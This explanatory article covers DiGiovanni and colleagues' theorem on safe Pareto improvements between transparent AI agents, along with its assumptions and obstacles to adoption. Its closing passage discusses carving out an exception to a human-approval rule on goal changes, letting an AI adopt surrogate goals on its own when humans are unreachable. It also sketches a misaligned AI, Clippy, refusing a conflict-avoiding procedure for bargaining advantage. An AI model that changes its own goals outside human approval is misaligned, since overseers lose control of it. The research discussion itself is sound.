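Each party has to want to take part in a safe Pareto improvement, even if all of them would gain from it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that transparent agents can each have reason to accept one that guarantees every agent a result at least as good for it as the efficient outcome it likes least.

Suppose the only efficient deals in the 60–60 example are a 60–40 split, a 40–60 split, and lotteries between them. The worst of these for either agent gives it 40 units, so the guarantee is 40 each, compared with 25 from a war. The agents could get 40 each by throwing away 20 units.

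Each agent submits a program that contains its usual demands and a fallback, which is a set of outcomes the agent would accept if the demands clash. This set can depend on the other agent's program. If the demands do clash, the programs select an outcome that is in both sets. Using sets instead of single outcomes makes it less likely that the agents will clash again over the fallback.

The proof relies on each agent being able to safely add outcomes to its set, provided the other agent gets no more from them than it would from its own least preferred efficient outcome, or than it would have had anyway if that is more. The addition changes nothing if the existing programs already do well enough, and otherwise it can only help. Adding anything more generous could give the other agent a reason to hold out for it.

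The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agents choose their programs independently, and can read each other's code.
- They know each other's payoffs and possible strategies.
- Each believes that the other won't bargain harder in response to the additional outcomes.
- The rule for picking from the overlap never leaves anyone worse off when the programs add outcomes that are at least as good for everyone.
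- An agent that is indifferent between two programs picks the one that accepts more outcomes.

For linear agents that can divide a resource in any way, the guarantee is weak. One efficient outcome gives A everything and B nothing, and another does the reverse, so each agent's least preferred efficient outcome gives it 0. The war leaves each with an expected 25 units, which is already more than the theorem guarantees. The theorem helps only when conflict would be worse than giving up everything. In Macé and colleagues' example, two countries dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 50 in a war. With the guarantee, they avoid that loss, but neither is sure to get any of the territory. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, for some beliefs the agents might have, they won't do better than the guarantee.

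### What could prevent adoption

DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but sees several ways the AIs or their developers could rule them out too early.

An agent might worry that agreeing to a procedure that prevents costly conflict will make others bargain harder. In DiGiovanni's 2023 post, a misaligned AI called Clippy expects an aligned AI called Friendly to back down in a dispute. Clippy refuses such a procedure because it would let Friendly safely demand more.

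Friendly could promise to make the same demands whether or not Clippy takes part, a condition that DiGiovanni calls participation independence. A stricter condition requires Friendly to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that Clippy wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known there would be no simulation, meets only the first condition. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary. Both conditions are hard to verify because they concern what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

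The parties might also insist on different improvements. A might accept only a lottery that reflects its 80% chance of winning a war, while B might accept only a fair coin flip. This disagreement would recreate the original dispute.

One weakness of the theorem is that it assumes agents commit independently, although unpublished work suggests the main argument may survive without this assumption. Another is that agents might decide how hard to bargain using only rough information, such as whether an opponent accepts safe Pareto improvements at all, and then demand more from those that do. Finally, the published version offers its fallback even to opponents that have made their demands more aggressive, so opponents have little to lose by demanding more. DiGiovanni thinks attaching a condition to the offer would probably fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

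Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. If the agent has already fixed its demands, a surrogate goal can't make it more careful about provoking threats.

Developers could also block these methods by accident. To keep an AI under control, a developer might forbid it to change its goals without human approval. If a war between AIs killed the people who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Its researchers have so far found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.
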